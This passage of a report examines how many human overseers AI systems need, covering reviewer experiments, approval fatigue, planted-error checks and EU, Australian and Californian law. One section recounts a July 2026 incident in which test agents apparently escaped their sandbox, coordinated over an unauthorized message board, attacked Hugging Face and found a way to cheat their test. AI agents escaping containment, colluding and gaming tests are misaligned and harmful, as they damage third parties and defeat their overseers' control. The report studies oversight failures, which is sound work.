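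Time spent on a task was a better sign. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. When they fixed the defect, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Measuring an overseer's effort by counting keystrokes could therefore make the most careful reviewers look idle.

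Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably separate good reviews from bad ones. A camera like the one Uber installed in its test cars, which could detect a driver looking at a phone, would not detect a reviewer who looks at the screen without checking what is on it.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and there was no overall difference between hidden defects before and after a visible failure. The result justifies a larger experiment, but it is too weak to base a schedule on.

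Participants also saw their results after the first three tasks, and their success rate with hidden defects rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Feedback may have helped, as it sometimes did in the laboratory experiments on vigilance. But every group received feedback, so practice could also explain the improvement.

Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This suggests that companies choosing overseers test their knowledge of the work before their familiarity with the agent. All 36 participants were between 19 and 35 and worked in a laboratory wearing recording glasses, so professionals reviewing code that they will have to maintain may do better.

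### What overseers want from the job

For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues ran four workshops to find out what makes oversight effective and bearable for the people doing it. Each group had three participants with a background in psychology or computer science and met twice, for two hours each time. In the first session, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two student test exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer.

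Participants often tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches that gave them a clearer purpose, such as looking for errors that the AI system was likely to make or making sure that borderline cases were fair. From their discussions, Faas and colleagues identified four needs:

- a clear understanding of their role and responsibilities
- insight into what the AI system could do and how it reached decisions
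- a way to contribute meaningfully to the work
- contact with other overseers and with the AI system

In the second session, the groups made paper mock-ups of screens that would meet these needs. Faas and colleagues then combined the results with an existing theory of job design to produce 12 recommendations for designing oversight screens. The theory holds that good work is stimulating, builds mastery, gives people autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands.

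The workshops had 12 participants and a short task, so they can't show how common these needs are or whether meeting them would help overseers catch more errors. They do identify a gap in the older rules, which make a job tolerable by limiting hours and workload but don't make it interesting or give the overseer a reason to care. This gap matters more for someone who approves requests all day than for a controller who actively directs aircraft.

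### Does overseeing AI wear people down?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that overseeing AI agents erodes the abilities the job depends on.

They argue that the user of an agent has to pursue a goal, follow what the agent is doing and judge whether each step is safe, while the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it. The user copes by taking shortcuts, such as assuming code is correct if it passes its tests. As in Bainbridge's argument, the user also loses skill at the underlying work, while more capable agents take on tasks that need better judgement.

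Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers can treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well and use it to train the next version. If tired users approve plans because the writing is smooth, training could favour smooth writing over sound planning, making the next version harder to oversee. This mechanism is possible, but Mitchell and colleagues do not demonstrate it in a real system.

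The paper argues from existing research and offers no new data. It combines two kinds of decline that have different remedies. Rest can restore a tired reviewer's attention within hours or days, but it can't restore a skill that has faded from lack of use. The evidence that attention declines is fairly good, and includes the laboratory work on vigilance and the falling catch rate among Anthropic's testers. The clearest evidence that skills fade is indirect. It comes from the studies of airline pilots and colonoscopy doctors, which could not rule out other causes.

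Dissanayake and colleagues did not find that experienced users of agents caught fewer defects, which counts slightly against the stronger claim that using agents wears down judgement. But the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect, and people with stronger skills may choose to use agents more, which could hide a decline. Following the same overseers for a year and testing them regularly without AI would give a better answer.

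Some people expect users to adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorize in advance. Others expect clearer explanations and better records to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but they note that a tired person may not read an explanation and that a convincing one can increase misplaced trust.

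They also reject the idea that better-behaved AI systems will make oversight unnecessary, because nobody has demonstrated systems that reliable and current rules still require oversight. Anthropic's experiment supports a more practical objection, that an automatic check may already handle routine requests better than a person does. Mitchell and colleagues partly accept this, since they recommend automatic checks for anything that does not need human judgement. If companies follow that advice, overseers will see fewer but harder requests, so approval fatigue should fall and maintaining skill should matter more.

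### Rotation, practice and planted errors

To limit fatigue, Mitchell and colleagues recommend compulsory breaks, sharing long tasks among several people, and rotating people between tasks or between versions of the same task with and without AI. To maintain skill, they recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work themselves. A programmer who reviews an agent's code would also write some code unaided, much as an airline pilot practises flying by hand.

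Rotating reviewers between two approval queues would probably achieve little, because they would still be clicking through requests. Rotating them into unaided work gives them both a change of activity and practice, but it reduces output. If five reviewers each spend half a day a week on it, the company loses 10% of its reviewing time, and the 500-request example would need almost six people instead of about five.

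Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether the overseer catches them. An overseer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or more training. Unlike most measures of attention, this directly tests whether the overseer catches errors. It also makes errors more common, which tends to improve detection. A planted error must be harmless if the overseer approves it. Anthropic ensured this by changing only the text that its testers saw.

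A company would need many planted errors to judge how well one reviewer catches mistakes. Suppose a reviewer sees 5 planted errors a day and catches 20 of 25 in a week. The score is 80%, but the reviewer's true catch rate could easily be from about 60% to 90%. After four weeks, with 80 of 100 caught, the range narrows to roughly 71% to 87%. Scores would also be misleading if the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones.

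Planting errors and recording how long people spend on each request are forms of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. An employer could use the results to punish overseers who missed errors because they had too many requests to read. Overseers who know their speed or rejection rate is recorded may also change that number without checking more carefully, for example by leaving a request open longer.

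To deal with overload more directly, Reid and colleagues propose that the company limit how many reviews each person does in a given period at a given level of risk. If requests exceeded the limit, the system would have to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. To check whether the limit was low enough, the company would compare how many planted errors people catch under their normal load with how many they catch when they have plenty of time.

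With three minutes per check and 4.8 hours of checking a day, the limit would be 96 requests per reviewer per day. Limiting requests this way resembles holding aircraft on the ground when too few controllers are available, and it may be easier to apply to agents because most software can wait, unlike an aircraft in flight. Reid and colleagues recommend these measures but give no evidence that companies have tried them and no number for the limit.

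### Who was watching in July 2026?

People can oversee agents by approving each action in advance or by letting them run and responding to alerts. In July 2026, agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments used an unauthorized message board.

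The table shows when people noticed. It draws on Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed that models in testing were reaching the open internet |
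| Saturday, June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert about agents using a message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided not to stop the test |
| July 8 | The main part of the attack began |
| Saturday, July 11 to Monday, July 13 | The attack peaked |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
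| Sunday, July 19 | An internal monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity |
| July 20 | OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible |

OpenAI took 12 days from the start of the main attack to trace it to its own agents, and by then the victim had already gone public. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible after it asked Hugging Face to revoke its access credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. The agents worked much faster. Greenblatt and the other investigators found that within four hours the agents had developed a general way to cheat on their test.

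The incident is not good evidence that OpenAI had too few people on duty. On-call staff dealt with the alert on Saturday, June 27, so at least some staff were available outside the working week. The timeline does not show who was on duty during the weekend of July 11, how many people there were, or whether anyone was assigned to watch these agents. Greenblatt and two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI, but their aim was to understand the models' behaviour, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

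The incident is better evidence of a failure of judgement. Two weeks before the attack peaked, the monitoring tool raised an alert and people investigated it, but they let the test continue. OpenAI has since acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. More staff might have helped if one of them had questioned the decision. It would probably have helped more to require that any agent found outside its permitted environment be stopped until a senior person approved a restart.

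Afterwards, OpenAI said it would restrict network access during tests and monitor its agents' tool use more closely. CyberScoop reported that staff would receive alerts about problems within 30 minutes, and OpenAI's plan of action includes a more centralized incident response process. Faster alerts don't ensure that enough people are on duty to receive them, or that those people have the authority and training to stop a test.

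Those details matter more for alerts than for approval requests. Agents wait for an answer to an approval request, but they carry on after an unanswered alert unless the company has set them to pause automatically. A company that relies on alerts without an automatic pause therefore needs a qualified person available whenever its agents are running, including nights and weekends.

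## What the law already requires of those who employ AI overseers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The provider, which develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it, and the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority, must supply the people who oversee it.

Many overseers fall outside these duties. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a briefing by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the high-risk fields. Approving a programming agent's commands will usually not count as high-risk, and separate EU legislation covers most vehicles and aircraft. General labour and safety law covers more overseers, though legislators wrote it with other jobs in mind.

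### What Article 14 requires of the system

Article 14 concerns design. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to build high-risk systems so that overseers can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
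- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop the system with a button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state

This list covers detection, judgement and intervention. Unlike rules on staffing and rest, it includes a clear display and the power to stop the machine.

The weakest requirement is the one on automation bias, because being aware of the bias may not help much. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment missed most of the hidden defects despite a warning. Another weakness is that the duty falls on the provider, while the deployer controls the things that tempt people to skim, such as queue length, targets and shifts.

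Article 14 sets a minimum number of overseers in only one case. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by matching faces on a street camera to a list, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. People who check separately are less likely to make the same mistake.

The rule sets no minimum time for a check. Suppose a system produces 200 matches a day. If a check takes three minutes, checking every match twice takes 20 hours, or about four people's work if each spends 4.8 hours a day checking. If a check takes ten seconds, two people can each check the whole list in 33 minutes. The rule also doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation, if EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

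### Competence, training, authority and support

Article 26(2) of the AI Act sets out the deployer's main duty, which is to assign oversight to people who "have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The Act doesn't define these four terms, so what they require depends on what a regulator or court considers necessary.

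*Competence* presumably means the ability to do what Article 14 lists. The overseer of a system that ranks job applicants, for example, would have to recognize a bad ranking as well as know how to use the software. Deployers must assign people who currently have the competence, which suggests that someone whose skill has faded no longer qualifies. This affects headcount because only competent people count towards staffing cover. However, the Act creates no licence or test for overseers, so the employer judges who is competent.

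*Training* could require an employer to set aside paid time for practice, including practice with failures, because people don't learn to stop a system safely just by reading about it. One day every three months would take up about 2% of a 1,660-hour working year, or roughly 207 eight-hour shifts, and would cost little compared with hiring. But Article 26(2) specifies no hours, content or interval, so a company, unlike an airline or a nuclear plant, could argue that a single course on the first day is enough.

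*Authority* has the clearest meaning, because Article 14 already lists the powers to override and stop the system. It can also affect staffing. If a system runs all the time and the only person allowed to stop it works 40 hours a week, nobody with that authority is at work for the other 128 hours. This arrangement is risky because Article 26(5) requires a deployer with reason to think that a system presents a serious risk to suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. The Act leaves open whether the overseer may act alone or must first ask a manager, and what happens to an overseer who stops a system that turns out to be working properly.

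*Support* is the broadest of the four terms and the one that would most naturally include a workload limit. It could mean enough colleagues to share the queue, cover for breaks and enough time for each decision, or little more than a help desk. The Act's preamble, which courts use to interpret its articles, lists competence, training and authority as things overseers need, but that passage omits support.

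Rest is the hardest of the older guarantees to find in this sentence. A regulator could argue that an overseer who has been awake for 20 hours lacks the necessary competence, but "competence" normally describes a person's general ability, not their condition on a particular night. A more convincing argument would be that "support" includes relief from a colleague.

I think a regulator would be most likely to win where the workload makes careful review impossible, such as when one reviewer has 35 seconds for a check that takes three minutes. It would be much harder to show that four reviewers are too few when the company's own analysis supports four. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) argues more broadly that the AI Act and the EU's data protection law do too little about the quality of oversight and about giving overseers a place in a company's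 governance.

### The deployer's freedom to organise its own resources

Article 26(3) makes a demanding interpretation of these words harder to defend. Under it, the duty to assign competent overseers does not affect the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" in carrying out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. A company accused of having too few reviewers would surely cite this provision.

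The deployer is free to decide how to arrange oversight, but the people it assigns must still have what they need. A company could reasonably hire four more reviewers or slow its system down, but it would struggle to justify doing neither. The same paragraph preserves the deployer's obligations under other EU and national law, including labour law.

A provider could set a specific numerical limit in its instructions for use. Article 14(3) lets providers identify oversight measures for deployers to carry out, and Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow the instructions. If the instructions for a hiring system said that one person should review no more than 60 applications a day, a deployer that assigned someone 300 would probably be in breach, and no one would have to decide what "support" means. Providers have little commercial reason to write such a limit, because it would make their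 product look more expensive to run than a competitor's.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for smaller companies. Yet many deployers seem to expect little scrutiny of their overseers. Sharma, in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, reports that companies tend to offer an organizational chart as proof that they comply with Article 26(2). This is his impression from assessing about a dozen organizations that sought his help as a consultant. He would rather see a named reviewer, the reviewer's powers, the events that trigger intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happened. A company could produce all of that while leaving far too much work to a single, exhausted reviewer.

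### Later start dates, and what guidance could add

Articles 14 and 26 don't apply yet. An amendment that came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the original start date for most high-risk systems, postponed them. They will apply to the stand-alone systems listed in the Act's Annex III from December 2, 2027, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028.

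Article 111(2) exempts systems that were on the market before the high-risk rules took effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities, however, face a separate deadline. A person hired in 2026 to oversee a system whose design never changes significantly could therefore work for years without the protection of Article 26(2).

The stated reason for the delay was that technical standards and the bodies that assess compliance weren't ready, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent website about the Act. The page lists 11 changes. None affects the oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26, but one weakens a related duty in Article 4, which already applies to AI systems at every level of risk. Article 4 used to require companies to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI responsibly. Companies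 now only have to take measures to support AI literacy. For someone overseeing a programming agent, Article 4 may be the Act's only rule on competence, and an employer can now comply by taking such measures even if the overseer learns nothing from them.

Guidance could define the four words more specifically before 2027. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published a guide to Article 14. The European Union's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) covers the subject more generally. Regulators may draw on such documents, but a deployer doesn't break the law merely by departing from them.

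Technical standards carry more legal weight, because regulators presume that a system built to an official EU standard meets the Act's design requirements. That presumption covers Article 14 but not the deployer's duty in Article 26(2). Even a standard that covered workload well would therefore bind deployers mainly by leading providers to include workload limits in their instructions.

### "Sufficient human resources" for platform workers

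The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, the same year as the AI Act, sets a more explicit staffing requirement. It covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo, whose software assigns jobs to workers and can suspend their accounts. Article 10(2) requires these companies to ensure "sufficient human resources" to oversee and evaluate how individual automated decisions affect workers.

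The overseers must have the competence, training and authority they need, including authority to override the software. Platforms may not dismiss, discipline or punish them for doing their job. Someone who reinstates a suspended driver may annoy a manager who trusts the software, and an overseer who fears the consequences cannot freely use that authority. The AI Act protects people who report breaches of the law, but does not similarly protect an overseer who simply overrides the system.

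Either side in a dispute over the AI Act could use this comparison. An employer could argue that EU lawmakers knew how to require enough staff and chose not to in Article 26(2). An overseer could reply that "necessary support" is broad enough to include staff, and that overseeing a high-risk system requires at least as many people as the tasks demand. The employer's argument seems the stronger reading of the text, especially given Article 26(3), but the overseer's fits the law's purpose better.

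"Sufficient" is not a number, but other parts of the directive help to measure it. A human being must take any decision to suspend or terminate a worker's account. Workers can also ask for a review of important decisions, and the platform must send a precise, reasoned reply within two weeks. Suppose a platform receives 2,000 requests for review in a fortnight and a proper answer takes 30 minutes. Then:

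2,000 requests × 0.5 hours = 1,000 hours

10 working days × 4.8 hours = 48 hours per reviewer

1,000 ÷ 48 ≈ 21 reviewers

A platform with seven reviewers could meet the deadline by spending only ten minutes on each request, so an inspector would have to read a sample of the replies as well as check their dates. Late or copied replies would be good evidence that the platform's resources were insufficient, and the inspector would not have to decide how many reviewers it needed.

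Platforms must evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved, and give the representatives the results. A platform with more than 250 workers in a country must also pay, within reason, for an expert to advise those representatives when it plans major changes to its systems. Data protection authorities can fine platforms for breaches of Article 10 that concern data protection, up to the ceiling for serious breaches of EU privacy law (€20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher). Platforms must disclose how many people work through them and for how long on average, but the list of required disclosures omits another useful figure, the number of people who oversee the software.

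### Three of 27 countries were ready

A directive binds governments, which must write it into national law before it binds private companies. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to do this. By late November only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). Eight governments, including Germany's, had not published a draft, and France's labour minister had acknowledged that France would miss the deadline.

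On the day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, gave the same count and said that about half of the other 24 countries were debating legislation, though few were likely to pass it in time. Simet also works for Human Rights Watch, so this isn't independent confirmation. Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) had reported on October 27 that no country had fully transposed the directive. The counts may differ because countries passed laws in November or because Legal 500 took a stricter view of what counts as full transposition.

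On deadline day, the European Commission urged governments to adopt the rules "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*. The Commission can take a government to the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose a lump sum and daily penalties. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for its delay in adopting an earlier directive on whistleblowers. But some governments may be waiting to see whether the EU weakens the directive, because employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of it.

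For now, a platform's overseer in Berlin or Paris can't rely on Article 10 against the platform. When governments implement the directive, they may go further than it requires, as Poland's draft does on employment status and reporting. A national parliament could likewise replace "sufficient" with a minimum number of overseers or a maximum number of cases.

### What overseers are owed as ordinary workers

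Overseers employed in the EU already have some protection as workers. The Working Time Directive of 2003, which member states wrote into national law long ago, contains the numbers that the AI Act lacks:

- an average of no more than 48 hours a week, usually measured over up to four months
- at least 11 hours of rest in every 24
- a further 24 hours of rest every week
- a break in any working day longer than six hours
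- for night workers, an average of no more than 8 hours in 24

The EU's weekly average of 48 hours is lower than the 54 hours that American nuclear plants may use, but the EU measures it over a much longer period. Over 17 weeks, it allows 816 hours of work. The minimum rest periods allow six 13-hour days a week, or 78 hours including breaks. An employer could in principle schedule ten 78-hour weeks in a row, using 780 of the 816 hours, if the remaining seven weeks were almost empty. Few employers would do this, and national rules are often stricter, but the possibility shows that the directive was not designed to limit cumulative fatigue in people who watch for rare faults.

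It does even less about the vigilance decrement. Someone can watch a screen for nearly six hours before the directive requires a break.

A provision on night work could be more useful. If a night worker's job involves special hazards or "heavy physical or mental strain", the 8-hour limit applies to each 24-hour period in which they work at night, not to an average. National law or collective agreements define which jobs qualify. Vigilance tasks are mentally demanding, so a union or government could make a good case for including overseers. Their night shifts would then have a firm limit without any change to the AI Act.

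The directive has gaps too. Member states can let workers agree individually to exceed the 48-hour average, and can exempt senior staff who control their own time. A company can also move the work outside the EU. The AI Act's duty to assign competent overseers applies to the deployer, whereas working-time law generally depends on where the overseer works, so someone who supervises a European system from another continent may have the Act's protection but not the directive's.

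The EU's 1989 Framework Directive on health and safety covers more of what makes oversight difficult, though it sets no working hours or staffing levels. Employers must assess risks to their workers in every aspect of the job and give them safety training, repeated when necessary. They must also adapt work to the individual, partly to ease monotonous work and work at a set pace. A 1990 directive requires employers to interrupt screen work periodically with breaks or changes of activity. An approval queue that delivers a new request every 35 seconds is hard to reconcile with these duties.

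The main limitation of these requirements is that they protect the overseer's health rather than the quality of oversight. A healthy, comfortable overseer who is bored can still miss most of the dangerous requests. Labour inspectors who found excessive stress could order an employer to reduce the workload, which might also improve detection, but they would have no reason to measure how many errors the overseer catches.

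New South Wales, an Australian state, has applied the same approach directly to software. A recent amendment to its work safety legislation covers digital work systems, which include AI and automation. A business must ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that allocating work through such a system doesn't put workers' health and safety at risk. It must consider whether the system creates excessive workloads, performance targets or surveillance. The law is mainly about people such as warehouse staff and delivery riders, but an AI agent or its software is arguably allocating work too when it sends requests to a reviewer. If so, safety inspectors could examine the reviewer's queue, although the law sets no numerical limit for them to enforce.

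### California's human reviewer

On September 30, 2026, California's governor signed SB 947, which restricts how employers use automated systems to discipline or fire people. It takes effect on July 1, 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) prohibits employers from relying solely on such a system for these decisions. An employer that relies primarily on one must direct a human to corroborate the decision, using either the data behind the system's output or other evidence such as personnel files and witness interviews.

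The employer may not use the output to discipline or fire an employee if the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or if the employer can't corroborate it. The reviewer's power here is more specific than the "authority" in the AI Act, because the law itself specifies what follows from the reviewer's conclusion.

The statute does little to ensure that the reviewer can reach a sound decision. It sets no minimum time for a review, no limit on how many cases one person handles, and no standard of training or competence. It also lets the reviewer rely on the same data as the system. If software recommends firing a warehouse worker for a low scanning rate, a reviewer could confirm the rate from the scanner's records in a minute without checking whether the scanner was broken.

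An earlier version of the bill would have prevented this more effectively. According to a California Legislature analysis, it would have required the reviewer to conduct an independent investigation and compile supporting information. An investigation takes time and leaves evidence of how much work the reviewer did, though the requirement would not have guaranteed that the reviewer was competent. Legislators removed it before the bill passed.

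They also removed workers' own right to sue, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law instead, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. If a careful review takes two hours of a manager's time at $60 an hour, it costs $120, and the penalty alone would justify that cost only if the employer had more than a 24% chance of having to pay. Courts can also award punitive damages and lawyers' fees, so the risk may be much higher in a serious case.

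Once an official shows that an employer used an automated system in a disciplinary decision, the law requires the employer to prove that it either complied or didn't rely primarily on the system, so a company would be wise to record what its reviewers looked at. The law also bans retaliation against employees who help enforce it. The ban doesn't mention reviewers, but it might protect one who refuses to confirm a bad decision.

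The new California law is narrow, however. In 2025 the governor vetoed a broader bill that would have covered independent contractors and most employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. A union can also waive the new law in a collective agreement that provides its own protection from management by algorithm.

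A companion law, AB 1883, could affect how employers monitor overseers. From January 1, 2027, it prohibits employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer emotions or collect data on nervous-system activity, with a safety exception whose scope is still unclear. A camera that detects when someone looks away from the screen would probably remain legal, but a headset that measures drowsiness from brain activity might be legal only under the safety exception.

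### Numbers, standards and neither

The table separates actual numbers from standards that an authority could enforce by judging whether an employer has done enough.

| Text | Number relevant to overseers | Standard an authority could enforce |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Two people to verify each remote biometric identification, with exceptions | A system that people can monitor, override and stop |
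| AI Act, Article 26(2) | None | Necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| AI Act, Article 4 | None | Measures to support AI literacy |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | None for staffing | Sufficient human resources, and no punishment for doing the job |
| Working Time Directive | 48 hours a week on average, 11 hours of daily rest, 8 hours for night work | Breaks in any day longer than six hours |
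| EU health and safety directives | None | Risk assessment, less monotony, and breaks from screen work |
| New South Wales law | None | No risk to health and safety from the way software allocates work |
| California's SB 947 | None | No use of an output that the reviewer finds wrong |

Of these texts, only the Working Time Directive limits working hours, and its limits apply to employees in general. The AI Act's rule on biometric identification is the only one that sets a number of people, and it applies to each decision rather than each shift. None of the texts caps the number of decisions, alerts or agents one person may handle, or sets an interval for retesting an overseer's skill.

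Some of these standards would be easier for an authority to enforce than others. "Sufficient human resources" is the most promising for staffing, because an inspector can compare the number of overseers with the number of cases and the time each case takes. "Necessary support" would require the same comparison, but the inspector would first have to establish that support includes colleagues. Article 4 is close to unenforceable as a test of competence, because a company can point to a training course even if its staff learned nothing from it.

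California's law sets no numerical or other standard for the reviewer's own working conditions. An employer could give one untrained person 300 dismissals to confirm in a day, and the statute would directly require only that the person corroborate each one.

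## What the cases share and where AI oversight differs

Rules for overseers can specify how many qualified people must be present, how long they may work, how much each may handle and how recently they must have proved their skill. The table compares who sets these requirements and what happens when an organization can't meet them.

| | What the rule counts | Who sets the limit | What happens in a shortage | Who checks |
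|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants (US) | Licensed operators on shift, hours, rest, test results | The NRC, or the company with the NRC's approval | The company calls in relief or, for hours only, grants a waiver. The NRC can order a shutdown | Company supervisors, then NRC inspectors |
| Air traffic control (US) | Hours, rest, time on position, aircraft per sector | The FAA, partly by agreement with the union | Overtime, combined positions or fewer flights | The FAA, which is also the employer |
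| Airlines | Pilots in the cockpit, test results, recent landings | Aviation regulators | The flight waits for a qualified crew | Examiners who work for the airline, with the regulator's approval |
| Remote driving (Germany) | Vehicles per driver, hours, skill | The transport ministry | The authorities revoke the operating permit | The vehicle's owner, then the authorities |
| Driverless taxis (Waymo) | Mainly the company's own staffing level | Waymo | Cars wait for an answer | Mostly Waymo |
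| Programming agents | Usually nothing | The company or the user | Requests wait, or people approve them faster | Often nobody |
| High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act (mostly from December 2027) | Competence, training, authority and support, without numbers | The deployer | The Act doesn't say | National authorities |

Employers do much of the checking in the older industries too, but in those industries a shortage of qualified people can stop the work.

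### What gives way when people are missing

The daily output of a review team is

*D* = *N* × *H* × *R*

where *D* is the number of decisions a day, *N* the number of qualified reviewers, *H* the hours each spends reviewing and *R* the number of decisions each makes per hour. Five reviewers who work for six hours at four decisions an hour handle 120 a day. If one of them leaves and the organization still wants 120, the other four must review for 7.5 hours or make five decisions an hour. The organization could also put an unqualified person in the empty seat, as American air traffic facilities sometimes do with partly trained controllers.

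Each of these responses weakens one protection to preserve another. A staffing floor alone leads to overtime, an hours limit alone leads to faster work, and a workload limit alone leads to less qualified staff. Keeping all the protections requires reducing *D*. A stop rule does this by requiring the operation to slow down or stop when qualified people are missing. It is the most valuable thing AI oversight could borrow from the older industries, because the other limits are hard to keep without it.

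A stop rule also makes a shortage visible. Reid and colleagues warn that "oversight saturation", in which agents produce more than people can properly review, can exist long before any particular failure gets through. When a team stops accepting cases, a backlog builds up that a manager can't easily overlook.

Stopping is expensive, so there is pressure to weaken the rule that requires it. This may be why the FAA relaxed its rest periods instead of cutting traffic. A company that profits from every decision its AI system makes would face the same pressure, so someone outside the company needs the power to enforce the stop.

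Stopping also has to be safe. Gaube and colleagues point out that controllers can't park or pause an aircraft in flight, which is why traffic managers hold planes at their departure airports. Some AI systems are similar. A device that delivers insulin automatically can't switch off when its overseer goes home, so it needs a safe fallback. But an agent that needs permission to publish code can usually wait until morning.

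The AI Act requires suspending a system that may present a serious risk, but it doesn't mention missing overseers. A regulator could close much of this gap by issuing guidance that a missing overseer counts as such a risk.

### What scholars have made of the comparison

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), the fullest legal treatment of the subject, argues that lawmakers too often add a person to an automated decision and assume this solves the problem. It calls this the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old habit of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Combining people and machines creates problems that neither has alone, such as clumsy handovers and misplaced trust. The paper therefore recommends that lawmakers regulate the whole system, starting with a clear statement of what the person is there to do.

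An organization may include a person in AI oversight for reasons other than catching errors, such as to treat someone with dignity, explain a decision, preserve a job or take the blame. Control-room rules suit error correction. They would do little for someone whose real function is to absorb liability, though they might make the arrangement look respectable.

Crootof and colleagues draw lessons from three American regulatory systems. Railroad regulators write detailed rules for automatic train controls, including a limit of seven colours on a display. The NRC's regulations are general but refer to a 563-page guideline on control-room design. The Food and Drug Administration requires makers of certain medical devices to test them with users, and offers broader advice because users and settings vary so much.

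One railroad rule that would transfer especially well to AI oversight requires companies to record their assumptions about human performance so that they can later compare them with experience. Under a similar rule, a deployer whose safety case relies on reviewers catching 90% of errors would have to record that figure and then check it against the reviewers' actual performance.

A railroad rule requires designers to keep the operator "in the loop" for at least 30 minutes at a time, to prevent overreliance on the machine. In laboratory vigilance tasks, most of the decline in detection happens within the first 30 minutes. The rule therefore makes sense for an operator with something to do, but it would be a poor model for someone who only watches a screen.

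The article also criticizes the 2021 draft of the AI Act for not requiring organizations that use high-risk systems to train overseers, give them authority or plan their schedules to reduce fatigue. The final Act covers training and authority in Article 26(2) but still doesn't mention schedules. Crootof and colleagues offer lessons on design, training and organization, but they don't propose numerical limits on schedules, a minimum crew or a stop rule.

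All three of their examples are industries where failures can kill, and they caution that such heavy regulation may not be worth its cost elsewhere. Deaths are also easier to count than unfair decisions, so a regulator can more easily tell whether a railroad rule is working than whether a reviewer is protecting applicants from discrimination.

Gaube and colleagues apply their oversight framework to air traffic control. In their account, controllers use AI tools that predict flight paths and recommend ways to avoid conflicts, and every decision to accept or override a recommendation is an act of oversight. This oversight can fail if the controller's workload is too high, or if the controller and supervisor each think the other is responsible. To spread the load, a supervisor can split a busy sector or merge quiet ones.

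The case is useful because it treats workload as something a supervisor must manage during the shift. It leaves out rest requirements and limits on time on position, although real controllers have both. A company could fill in the framework's template, describe its oversight thoroughly, and still leave one person on duty for 14 hours.

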